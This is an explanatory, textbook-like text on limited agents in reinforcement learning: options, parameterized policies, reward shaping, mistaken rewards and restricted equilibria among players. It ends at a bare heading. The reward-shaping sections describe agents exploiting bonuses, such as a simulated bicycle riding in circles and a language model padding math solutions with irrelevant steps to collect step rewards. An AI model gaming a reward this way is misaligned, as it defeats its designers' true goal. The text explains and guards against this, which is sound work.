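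If the agent keeps its primitive actions, adding options cannot, in theory, make its best policy worse, because every original policy is still available. Removing the primitive actions can. Suppose a robot in a long corridor has only two routines, which move it four squares left or right, and its charger is six squares to the right. It can reach squares 4 and 8 but never stop at 6. If it can also take single steps, it can reach the charger with one routine and two steps.

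Bowling and Veloso note that designers of agents for large or continuous state spaces often have to give up primitive actions anyway. One reason is the number of sequences to search. Over 200 steps, five primitive actions give 5²⁰⁰ sequences, while three routines of 20 steps each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049. An agent that keeps both primitive actions and routines has even more sequences to try than one with primitive actions alone. The theoretical guarantee concerns the best policy available, but an agent with limited training time may find a better policy in the smaller set.

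How much an agent loses by following ready-made inner policies depends on what behaviour those policies cover. For an agent that can only choose among such policies, *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) measures the error in each state by adding up the differences between the ideal action probabilities and the closest ones the agent can produce. If a robot should always pass but its inner policies let it pass at most 80% of the time, the error is 0.2 for passing plus 0.2 for all other actions, or 0.4 in total. Small errors can grow into large losses in a long task because each one also affects the situations the agent faces later. A wider range of inner policies can in principle make the loss as small as the designer likes.

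Reusing the solution to a subproblem causes a similar loss for a different reason. The solution may be perfect for the subproblem's goal, but that goal may leave out something that matters to the larger task.

Suppose a robot has learned to get the ball to the halfway line as fast as possible. It can go through a gap on the left in four steps or one on the right in six. Most of the defenders are on the left, so the robot goes on to score 40% of the time from there and 80% of the time from the right. If a goal is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and we ignore the time after the halfway line, the two routes are worth

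$$0.9^4\times0.4\approx0.26\quad\text{and}\quad0.9^6\times0.8\approx0.43.$$

The reused solution takes the left gap because it was designed only to reach the line quickly. The left gap would have been the right choice if both gaps had led to equally good positions. In 1999, Bowling and Veloso derived a bound on the loss from reusing subproblem solutions in tasks where the only reward comes from reaching a goal.

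### Policies with too few parameters

State abstraction is a simple kind of *parameterized policy*, with one set of adjustable probabilities for each group of states. Other parameterized policies let behaviour vary within a group, but only in limited ways.

Suppose a robot decides whether to shoot or pass from its distance $d$ to the goal, using two parameters:

$$\Pr(\text{shoot})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_0+\theta_1 d)}}.$$

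As the distance grows, this probability always rises, always falls or stays the same. If a defender usually stands where they block shots from two metres, the robot should shoot from one metre and three metres but pass from two. No values of $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ produce that policy. If the three distances are equally common and the right choice earns 1 each time, the robot's average can get close to 2/3 but never above it, however long it trains.

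Approximate value estimates restrict an agent less directly, because an error matters only if it changes the agent's choice. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, estimates of 5 and 4 still lead the agent to choose the better action, while estimates of 9.4 and 9.5 lead it to choose the worse one, even though they are more accurate.

### What a network can't represent and what training fails to find

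Most modern agents use neural networks. When such an agent plays badly, the network may be unable to represent a good policy, or training may have failed to find one that it can represent. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) distinguishes these causes with its definition of *expressibility*. A set of functions can express a task if it contains a correct function, whether or not anyone could find that function from data.

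*Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) tests the distinction on small networks that learn arithmetic tasks, such as calculating $a+5b$. The networks are simple enough for a theorem to predict which tasks each one can represent. In 585 training runs, all 510 predicted to fail did, and 74 of the 75 predicted to succeed did. The one exception succeeded after longer training. Limits on what these networks could represent therefore explained nearly every failure.

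Other tasks show the opposite pattern. A parity function computes whether the number of 1s in a chosen set of inputs is odd or even. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that a standard network whose size is proportional to the number of inputs can represent any such function. But it proves that gradient descent, the usual way to adjust a network's parameters, can't learn all of them in a reasonable number of steps. The proof covers gradient descent on the full set of training data, not the more common versions that use random samples. It also concerns only the hardest functions, so most could still be easy to learn.

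For larger problems without such theorems, researchers can vary one thing at a time. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) trained networks of three sizes on the same 256,000 examples, repeating the training 100 times per size from different random starts. Larger networks came closer to a reference solution. Networks of the same size can represent the same policies, so the differences among their 100 results must come from training. The improvement with size is harder to interpret, because a larger network may also be easier to train.

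Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguishes two ways an agent can fail even when its network is large enough. It may never come across good behaviour, or it may come across it but fail to learn from it. Berseth proposes a way to estimate how much performance an agent loses to the second failure.

A large network may also receive too little information. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) gives a formula for robots that learn by imitating an expert. Let $H$ be everything that has happened so far, $Z$ the part that reaches the final stage of the network and $A$ the expert's action. The average mismatch between the expert $p$ and the robot's policy π is

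$$\mathbb{E}\,D\big(p(A\mid H)\,\|\,\pi(A\mid Z)\big)=I(A;H\mid Z)+\mathbb{E}\,D\big(p(A\mid Z)\,\|\,\pi(A\mid Z)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The term $I(A;H\mid Z)$ is the information about the expert's action that the robot lost when it reduced $H$ to $Z$. The last term is the mismatch that remains between the policy and the best prediction possible from $Z$.

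Suppose an absent-minded driver imitates an expert who continues at half of the intersections and leaves at the other half. The driver can't tell the two kinds of intersection apart, so it lacks one bit of information. If its network is also so crude that it always continues with probability 0.9, this adds about 0.74 bits to its mismatch with the expert. A better network could remove only the 0.74 bits, because the driver needs memory to tell the intersections apart.

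Sometimes a network discards information it has received. In a maze from *Deep SPI* (2025), the agent sees an image of its position, which contains all the information it needs. In two of the cells, it has to choose between going up and going right. Going up is best in one cell but bad in the other, while going right is acceptable in both. If the network's internal representation merges the two cells, the best the agent can do is go right in both. To improve, it has to learn to represent them differently.

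## When does reward shaping make an agent play worse, and when is it harmless?

An agent that can perceive, represent and carry out the best policy may still play badly because its designer rewards it for something else. Designers usually have a good reason for doing this. If a soccer robot starts by moving at random and is rewarded only when it scores, it may play for a long time before it gets any reward to learn from. *Reward shaping* adds smaller rewards along the way. The robot then learns to play the implicit game, in which the extra rewards count, and it plays the explicit game well only if the policy it learns is also best there.

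Bowling and Veloso point out that a reward for moving the ball upfield can keep a robot from learning to pass back to an open teammate. In a made-up example, a robot has the ball six metres from its own goal line, and a goal is worth 1. The robot can dribble two metres forward and shoot, which scores 20% of the time. Or it can pass one metre back to a teammate, who shoots and scores 50% of the time. Play ends after either shot, so the pass is worth 0.3 more on average.

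Now the designer adds 0.2 for every metre the ball moves forward. Dribbling earns 0.4 in bonuses and 0.2 from goals, for a total of 0.6, while passing still earns 0.5. The robot learns to dribble, and more training won't help, because dribbling is the best policy for the reward it receives. A bonus below 0.15 per metre would have kept passing the better choice, but a designer can't calculate that limit without knowing both scoring rates.

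### A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly

The soccer robot collects its bonus once and then play ends, but an agent that can collect its bonus repeatedly may never finish its task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

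Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a path of four squares that leads to a goal. Each move between squares earns −1, and the move from the fourth square into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move forward between squares. A step forward and a step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 together, instead of −2. Going straight to the goal earns 106, but an agent that doesn't discount later rewards can earn more than that by stepping back and forth for long enough.

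The harm from the bonus depends on how much weight the agent gives future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, stepping back and forth forever is worth about 51 and going to the goal about 103, so the bonus does no harm. At 0.996, stepping back and forth is worth about 126 and going to the goal about 105. A more patient agent is therefore more likely to keep collecting this bonus instead of going to the goal.

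### Paying for progress and charging for setbacks

A natural repair is to take the bonus back whenever the agent loses the ground it gained. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact form this must take. The designer gives every state $s$ a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent then receives the extra reward

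$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses for its other rewards.

Suppose the four squares on Klassen's path have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 0. The table compares the three reward schemes without discounting.

| What the agent does | True reward | With 3 added for each step forward | With potential-based shaping |
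|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One step forward and one back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal from the first square | 97 | 106 | 97 |

Both kinds of shaping reward a step forward equally. But potential-based shaping takes away the 3 points when the agent returns, so going back and forth earns no net bonus.

The same cancellation happens on any route through any game. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

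$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)].$$

The terms $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last potentials remain, and over $N$ steps the total is

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

In an endless game with γ below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. Shaping then changes the agent's total reward by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so it can't change which policy is best.

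The soccer robot's bonus becomes harmless in the same way. Suppose the potential is 0.2 for each metre between the ball and the robot's own goal line, and 0 once play has ended. The ball starts with a potential of 1.2. Dribbling raises this to 1.6 and passing back lowers it to 1.0, but in both cases the shot that follows ends play and takes the potential to 0. The extra rewards therefore add up to −1.2 for either choice, so the pass is again better by 0.3.

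This argument also covers limited agents that choose among policies by total reward. If such an agent can use only some policies, it still ranks them from the starting state exactly as it would without shaping. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because few agents learn an optimal policy.

### The conditions for the guarantee

The cancellation fails if the last potential depends on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. Reaching the first is worth 0 and the second 100, but their potentials are 1,000 and 10. If the agent starts from a state with a potential of 0, it gets 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It prefers the worthless state whenever γ is above about 0.1.

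Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends, including when the designer cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. The state where such a run stops needs a potential of zero on that occasion, even if it has a different potential when the agent passes through it.

Without discounting, the theorem also requires a guarantee that the total reward is finite. According to Klassen, the usual condition is that every policy eventually reaches a final state where no more rewards are available.

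Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without the potential-based form makes a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular game, as the small soccer bonus was. The potential-based form is for designers who don't know enough about the game to check whether another bonus would be harmless. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the converse to designers who have certain kinds of partial knowledge about how the environment responds to actions. It also reviews later versions of the theorem in which the potential may depend on the action or the time step as well as the state.

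Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can still help an agent learn. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives only the true rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for state $s$. Shaping therefore affects which actions the agent tries early on, and a good potential helps it avoid many poor ones. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under optimal play, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train the agent.

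In their grid experiments, Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate instead. Each move gave a reward of −1 and succeeded with probability 0.8, so they estimated the number of moves left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct bonuses that can change the best policy. Studies that reported faster learning from potential-based rewards had mostly used grids or other simple systems.

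Step-by-step rewards for language models can create the same problem as the bicycle's bonus. Suppose a model solving mathematics problems gets 1 for a correct final answer and 0.1 for every correct step. A correct five-step solution earns 1.5, but 25 true and mostly irrelevant steps earn 2.5 even if the final answer is wrong. The designer could instead reward each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success, and reset that estimate to zero at the end. Without discounting, padding the solution would then earn nothing.

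### Shaping with more than one player

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping does not change the Nash equilibria of a game with several players. Their argument uses the same cancellation. If the other players' policies are fixed, shaping changes the value of all of one player's policies by the same amount. That player's best responses therefore stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria, which are the sets of policies in which every player is best-responding.

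Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved the result independently in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, and allowed each player to have a different potential. A soccer team can therefore shape its own robots' rewards without knowing how its opponents train theirs. Lu and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping changes the equilibria of some game.

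The Rock-Paper-Scissors player's bonus for playing Paper differs from a potential-based reward because it favours one move. The game has one state, so a potential-based reward would be γΦ(s) − Φ(s) after every move, which is the same for Rock, Paper and Scissors whatever the potential Φ.

Keeping the same equilibria doesn't guarantee that the players learn the same one. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two Q-learners in a short coordination game. The first player chooses between a safe branch, which pays 9, and a risky branch. On the risky branch, each player then chooses one of two actions, and they get 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. The three equilibria are taking the safe branch and matching on either action.

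Without shaping, the learners settled on a matching equilibrium in 72% of runs. A potential that was highest where the players had matched raised this share to 100%. After 2,000 of the 100,000 practice games, these learners were already more likely to match than the unshaped ones ever became. A misleading potential, which was highest where the players had failed to match, reduced the share to 0%.

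However, the misled players settled on the safe branch instead of learning to mismatch, probably because the potential led them to mismatch early on, which made the risky branch look bad. They settled after about 10,000 games, compared with 29,000 for the unshaped players.

Devlin and Kudenko then tried bonuses that were not potential-based, giving the players 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for mismatching. With the −10 penalty, a mismatch earned 30 in total, against 20 for matching and 9 for the safe branch. These players did learn to mismatch. Devlin (2013) concludes in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the single-agent guarantee becomes weaker in games. Potential-based shaping may change which behaviour the agents learn, but only to behaviour they could also have learned without it.

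The potential of final states matters here too. Grześ shows that if the coordination game ends as soon as the players mismatch, a large enough potential in that final state makes mismatching a new equilibrium.

### When players get the rewards slightly wrong

A player may also pursue the wrong rewards by mistake, for example because it estimated them from a poor model of the game. In *A Computational Characterization of Multiagent Games with Fallacious Rewards*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) treat the game with the mistaken rewards as an implicit game and ask how much damage an error of at most ε in each reward can do.

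In their example, the first player chooses up or down and the second chooses left or right. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

| Choices | True payoffs | Payoffs the players believe in |
|---|---|---|
| Up, left | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |
| Up, right | 9, −9 | 9, −11 |
| Down, left | −9, 9 | −11, 9 |
| Down, right | 10, 10 | 8, 8 |

In the true game, down gives the first player 1 more than up whatever the second player does, and right gives the second player 1 more than left whatever the first player does. The only equilibrium is down and right, where each player gets 10. The players underrate those two actions by 2, so up and left now look better by 1. Their only equilibrium becomes up and left, where each player actually gets −10. Errors of at most 2 therefore lower each player's payoff by 20.

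Even smaller errors, of just over 0.5, could have reversed both choices, because down and right are each ahead by 1. Procaccia and Rosenschein prove that an action is certain to remain a best response only if it beats every alternative by at least 2ε, since an error can lower its apparent reward by ε and raise another action's by ε.

The same result means that such errors can break any equilibrium in which a player randomises. A player randomises only between actions of equal value, and even the smallest error can make one of those actions better than the others. Rock-Paper-Scissors therefore has no equilibrium that survives every small mistake about the rewards.

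But a policy can stop being an equilibrium without losing much. For two-player zero-sum games, Procaccia and Rosenschein prove that a player who solves the mistaken game loses at most 2ε compared with the true game's value, $v$. A policy that guarantees $v$ in the true game guarantees at least $v-\varepsilon$ in the mistaken one, so the player's chosen policy must guarantee at least that much there. Returning to the true rewards can lower that guarantee by another ε, which leaves at least $v-2\varepsilon$. The bound holds against any opponent.

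Suppose a Rock-Paper-Scissors player believes that beating Rock with Paper pays 1.6 instead of 1, and solves the game as if it were zero-sum with that payoff. It then plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 6/18, 5/18 and 7/18. It plays Paper less often because it expects its opponent to avoid Rock. An opponent who notices can always play Rock, which beats Scissors, but this wins only 1/9 a round on average, compared with the 1.2 allowed by the bound.

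The two-by-two game doesn't break this bound, because the bound applies to what a player can guarantee. Down guarantees the first player −9 and up guarantees −10, so the mistake lowers its guarantee by only 1. The players had been earning 10 because each could rely on the other to choose well. If only the first player makes the mistake, the outcome is up and right, which lowers that player's payoff by 1 and the other player's by 19. The first player gets −10 only if the second player also makes a mistake. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, an opponent's mistakes can't push a player below the amount its own policy guarantees.

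Both results concern a single round. Over many steps, such errors add up, as they do when a designer merges states. A single agent that optimises the wrong reward may lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε when γ = 0.99. A small bonus can therefore do a lot of harm when an agent can collect it repeatedly.

A player can also mislead another on purpose. In another of Procaccia and Rosenschein's examples, both players get 1 in the only equilibrium. If the first player misreports its payoffs, the second expects it to choose up and responds by choosing right. The first player then chooses down and gets 2, while the second gets 0. With two players, a computer can efficiently determine whether such a lie would benefit the player telling it, but with three or more the problem is NP-complete.

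### When a different reward helps a limited agent

In the cases so far, a different reward could at best speed up learning or steer players towards a better equilibrium. It can do more for an agent with some other limitation. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated limited agents with many different rewards and judged each agent by the designer's true reward. The agents looked for worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors, each three squares long. Whenever an agent ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The true reward was 1 per worm.

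In the first experiment, the agents could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead. An agent too far away saw no reward within reach and moved at random. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the agent had not taken recently in its current position, which made it search systematically. With the best mixture of the two rewards, agents got more worms at intermediate planning depths, and the gain was sometimes as large as that from planning two moves further ahead. The added reward made no difference to an agent that could plan eight moves ahead, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere.

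The second experiment removed the limit on planning but hid the worm unless the agent was on the same square. The table shows the results converted to worms per 100,000 moves.

| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 1 |
| Moves at random | 600 |
| Rewarded for eating and for actions not taken recently | 7,450 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 11,530 |

The agent with the true reward did far worse than one that moved at random. It treated what it could see as the full state, so its plans ignored where it had already looked. The added reward made it behave somewhat as if it remembered the search, though it still had no such memory.

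A third test world had a dark room in the middle, where the agent could not tell two squares apart. The agent given the true reward kept going in and coming out on the same side. Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for entering places where the agent's predictions had been wrong and a small reward for trying unfamiliar actions. The agent then took the long way round and ate over six times as many worms. A reward tuned in a different world, where a fan blew the agent off course, worked just as well here.

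Potential-based shaping can also help an agent that plans only $d$ moves ahead. Over those moves, the discounted shaping rewards add up to $\gamma^d\Phi(s_d)-\Phi(s_0)$, so the agent favours moves that lead to a state $s_d$ with high potential. If the potential is a good estimate of the rewards obtainable after $s_d$, the agent chooses as if it planned further ahead, but a bad estimate may make it choose worse than it would have without shaping. The guarantee that shaping is harmless does not apply to such an agent, because the term $\gamma^d\Phi(s_d)$ depends on its moves and has not cancelled when its planning stops.

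Finding a helpful reward can take a lot of computation. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tried 54,000 rewards for a Q-learner that had to open boxes to get food. The food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 moves. The best reward favoured opening boxes as well as eating, so the agent learned where the boxes were and how to open them before there was any food to find. It then ran back and forth between the two boxes, while an agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one. Some of the other rewards made the agent open boxes more often but eat less, because it didn't stop to take the food.

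## Do stable outcomes still exist when the players are limited?

Unlike the worms in Sorg and colleagues' grid, opponents and teammates respond to the agent, and they may have limitations of their own. Players that keep adapting to one another can settle only if there is a set of policies that none of them wants to leave. Nash's theorem guarantees that such a set exists when the players can use every policy. Bowling and Veloso found that this guarantee often fails when some policies are unavailable.

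### Equilibrium among limited players

A *restricted best response* is a policy that earns a player the most, given what the others play, among the policies it is able to use. A *restricted equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a restricted best response to the others. In symbols, every player $i$ must have a policy $\pi_i$ in its restricted policy space $\overline{\Pi}_i$ such that

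$$V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\ \ge\ V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\quad\text{for every } \pi_i'\in\overline{\Pi}_i,$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies. In the game where one player must choose Paper half the time, the solution was a restricted equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, since the limited player would change its policy if someone removed the limitation.

Learning algorithms depend on such equilibria in two ways. Some, including Littman's minimax-Q and its successors, repeatedly calculate an equilibrium as they learn. Without one, most of these algorithms are not well defined, although minimax-Q can still look for the policy with the best worst case. Others, including ordinary Q-learning, try to find a best response to whatever the other players are doing. If several of these learners play each other and all settle, each must be playing a best response to the rest. That is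 an equilibrium, so if none exists, they can't all settle on best responses.

Rock-Paper-Scissors has no stable outcome if neither player can randomise. In each of the nine pairs of fixed choices, at least one player would do better by switching. If the first player chooses Rock, the second moves to Paper, the first to Scissors, the second to Rock, and so on without end. Two Q-learners face this problem.

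### Why convexity is enough in a one-state game

Bowling and Veloso prove that a one-state game always has a restricted equilibrium if every player's policy space is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its policies. The player who must choose Paper half the time has a convex policy space because it can use any mix of its two extreme policies. The players who can't randomise have only three separate policies, so their policy spaces aren't convex.

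The reason is that averaging two policies in a one-state game also averages their payoffs. If Rock and Scissors each earn 0.2 against some opponent, so does every mix of the two. A player's best responses therefore form a set without gaps.

A game in which each player chooses only one probability shows why gaps matter. A square can represent the players' choices, with the first player's probability along the bottom and the second player's up the side. Each player's best responses form a line, one running from left to right and the other from bottom to top. If neither line has a gap, the two must cross, and each player is best-responding to the other where they cross. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to any number of players and actions. For one-state games, Bowling and Veloso rely on a related theorem that J. B. Rosen proved in 1965.

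### A game with several states and no equilibrium

In larger games, convexity is no longer enough to guarantee a stable outcome. Martin Zinkevich found a counterexample, which Bowling and Veloso published. It is a zero-sum game that repeats a cycle of two steps.

In the starting state, the column player chooses L or R. The row player's choice has no effect there and nobody scores. L normally leads to a state called $s_L$ and R to a state called $s_R$, but with a small probability ε the game goes to the other one. In the new state, the row player chooses U or D and the column player chooses L or R again. The column player pays the row player 1 in only two cases:

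| State | The column player pays 1 if |
|---|---|
| $s_L$ | the row player chooses D and the column player chooses R |
| $s_R$ | the row player chooses U and the column player chooses L |

Play then returns to the start. An unlimited column player can always avoid paying by choosing L in $s_L$ and R in $s_R$.

Now suppose that each player must use the same action probabilities in all three states, as if it couldn't tell them apart. This policy space is convex, because the average of two policies that ignore the state is another policy that ignores the state. Let $p$ be the probability that the row player chooses U and $q$ the probability that the column player chooses L. The game reaches $s_L$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)q+\varepsilon(1-q)$, which equals $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)q$. The row player's average payoff per cycle is therefore

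$$(1-p)(1-q)\,[\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)q]\;+\;pq\,[(1-\varepsilon)-(1-2\varepsilon)q].$$

Discounting multiplies this by a constant, so it doesn't change which policies are best. The table shows the payoffs when ε = 0.1.

| Row player's policy | Column player always L | Column player mixes evenly | Column player always R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always U | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mixes evenly | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
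| Always D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Suppose the column player always chooses L. The row player's best response is U, which earns 0.10. The column player then does better by switching to R and paying nothing, the row player switches to D, and the column player switches back to L.

Randomising doesn't end this cycle as it would in Rock-Paper-Scissors, because the column player does better by repeating one choice. If it always chooses L, it reaches $s_L$ nine times out of ten, and it loses nothing by choosing L there. If it mixes, it often chooses L, reaches $s_L$, and then chooses R, the only choice there that can make it lose anything. Even when the row player mixes evenly, the column player loses 0.05 per cycle with either fixed choice and 0.25 with an even mix.

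Unlike in a one-state game, the column player's probability $q$ affects both which state the game reaches and what happens there. The payoff therefore contains a term in $q^2$, and averaging two policies no longer averages their payoffs. When $p=1/2$, always choosing L and always choosing R are both best responses, but no policy between them is, so the column player's line in the square has a break where it would have crossed the row player's.

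Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the details of the game. If ε were 0, the column player would lose nothing by always choosing L, and the game would have an equilibrium. If the two states swapped their payoffs, an even mix by both players would also be an equilibrium.

The row player can guarantee itself 0.05 per cycle by mixing evenly, but the column player can't hold it below 0.10, which it achieves by always making the same choice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when these two amounts are equal, whichever policies the players can use. Their result also implies that, with a gap of 0.05, at least one player can always gain 0.025 or more by switching policies, but there are policies from which neither can gain more than 0.05. Zinkevich's game is therefore never quite stable, but at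 ε = 0.1 the players have little to gain by switching.

### When an equilibrium is guaranteed

The game in the counterexample has no equilibrium because the column player's set of best responses has a gap, even though its policy space does not. Bowling and Veloso prove that an equilibrium exists if every player's policy space and every set of restricted best responses are convex. They then look for kinds of limitations and games that meet this condition.

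One way to meet it is to let the player choose separately in each state. Bowling and Veloso call a policy space *statewise convex* if each state has its own convex set of allowed action probabilities and the player can combine these choices freely. Against fixed opponents, such a player has a policy that is best from every state at once. Any two such policies have the same value in every state, so switching between them doesn't change the value, and a mix of them is also best. Bowling and Veloso prove this for discounted rewards.

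One example is a group of robots driving through hallways. The robots follow fixed routines between intersections and make new decisions only when every robot has reached an intersection. They know where every robot is and can choose different probabilities for each arrangement of robots at the intersections. An equilibrium exists no matter how the robots' goals conflict.

Another way is to remove the players' influence over the next state, which makes the game a *no-control* game. A policy then affects only the rewards in each state, so averaging two policies averages their payoffs, and ordinary convexity is enough to guarantee an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso describe a space probe on a fixed course whose instruments each decide when to collect data. Taking an atmospheric sample may block the camera's view, and two instruments may fail if they draw power at the same time, but neither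 changes the probe's course. An equilibrium therefore exists even if the instruments treat many positions as one.

In a *single-controller* game, only one player influences the next state. With discounted rewards, an equilibrium exists if that player's policy space is statewise convex and everyone else's is convex. For example, a railway may compete with a trucking company that can change its routes at short notice. The state is the rail network, which only the railway can change. An equilibrium exists if the railway can decide separately at each stage of construction, even if the trucking company uses the same mix of routes for many different networks.

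Zinkevich's game also has a single controller, since the row player never affects the next state. The column player's policy space is convex but not statewise convex, so the example shows that a general guarantee needs the stronger condition on the controller.

Team games, in which all players receive the same reward, have equilibria for a reason that doesn't involve convexity. Some combination of the players' available policies gives the team the highest value those policies allow. No player can improve on that combination alone, because anything better for one player would be better for the team. An equilibrium therefore exists even if the players can't randomise. Bowling and Veloso's example is a computer network in which each node sees only its own queue and the congestion on its outgoing links, and all the nodes try to maximise total traffic.

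Applied to the catalogue, these results separate limitations that act within each state from those that link states.

| Limitation | Form of the policy space | Games with a guaranteed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Broken actuators, hardwired behaviour, a fixed exploration rate | Statewise convex | All games with discounted rewards |
| State aliasing, state abstraction | Convex, but linked across states | One-state, no-control and team games, and single-controller games if the controller can choose separately in each state |
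| Parameterized policy | Usually not convex | Team games |
| No ability to randomise | Not convex | Team games |

The first row assumes that the exploring player can also randomise on purpose. A parameterized policy usually falls outside the convex cases because the average of two policies may need different parameter values in different states. For example, averaging two of the soccer robot's shooting curves usually gives a curve that its two parameters cannot produce.

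Bowling and Veloso treat implicit games more simply. An implicit game with discounted rewards is an ordinary stochastic game, so it has an equilibrium, and they carry this equilibrium over to the explicit game. This works for a broken motor, because the robot can't use the missing action. It is less convincing for reward shaping, because a player with a large bonus for Paper could earn more true reward by switching moves. Its play is stable only while it pursues the bonus.

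Most limitations that make large problems learnable link the agent's choices in different states. Bowling and Veloso acknowledge that such limitations are rarely statewise convex, so their theorems help least with large problems, where designers most need limitations.

### Players who forget

Game theorists have studied a closely related problem called *imperfect recall*, in which a player forgets something it once knew, such as its own last move. Wichardt published a zero-sum example with no equilibrium in 2008, four years after Bowling and Veloso's article. Tewolde and colleagues recast the example as a penalty shoot-out.

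The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking. By the second choice, it has forgotten the first. If the two choices differ, the shot misses. If they match, the shot goes in unless the goalkeeper dives to the same side.

A goal counts as 1 and anything else as 0. If the goalkeeper favours one side, the shooter does best to choose the other side both times, and the goalkeeper then wants to switch. In a stable pair of policies, the goalkeeper would therefore have to dive each way half the time. Against such a goalkeeper, the shooter scores half the time by always choosing the same side, but only a quarter of the time by choosing at random twice, because half of its shots then miss. But if the shooter always chooses the same side, the goalkeeper will dive there, so no pair of policies is stable. The shooter can guarantee an expected score of only 1/4, while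 the goalkeeper can guarantee only that it won't exceed 1/2.

In Bowling and Veloso's terms, the shooter has merged the state in which it first chose left with the state in which it first chose right. As in Zinkevich's game, two fixed policies are best responses, but an even mix of them is not.

A shooter that could toss one coin before the whistle and follow the result both times would restore the equilibrium and score half the time. This is a *mixed strategy*, in which a player draws a complete plan at random before the game. A player with a *behavioural strategy* makes a fresh random choice at each decision, as Bowling and Veloso's players do. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) restates Harold Kuhn's theorem that the two kinds of strategy can produce the same results if players have perfect recall. A forgetful player may do better with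 a mixed strategy, but Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed strategies because following the coin both times amounts to remembering it. Zinkevich's column player could cut its loss to 0.05 per cycle if it could toss a coin at the start of each cycle and remember the result for one more step.

Forgetting can greatly lower a player's score even in a game that has an equilibrium. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, define the *value of recall* as the amount a player would gain from perfect recall, and show that it has no general upper limit. The forgetful shooter could double its guaranteed score from 1/4 to 1/2 by remembering one choice.

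Designers sometimes make agents forget on purpose. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that must judge a driver's skill but is not allowed to store information about the driver. A tester may also want to keep an AI agent from knowing whether it is in a simulation or the real world, or from remembering what it did in earlier tests. These are rational limitations in the catalogue's terms, although the reason for them is privacy or safety, not a shortage of memory.

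A team whose members can't communicate is also equivalent to one forgetful player. For example, the shooter's two choices could be split between a robot that passes left or right and a teammate that runs left or right without seeing the pass. If the two robots must randomize independently, a match against a single defender may have no equilibrium in which the team as a whole plays a best response.

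### Can anyone tell whether an equilibrium exists?

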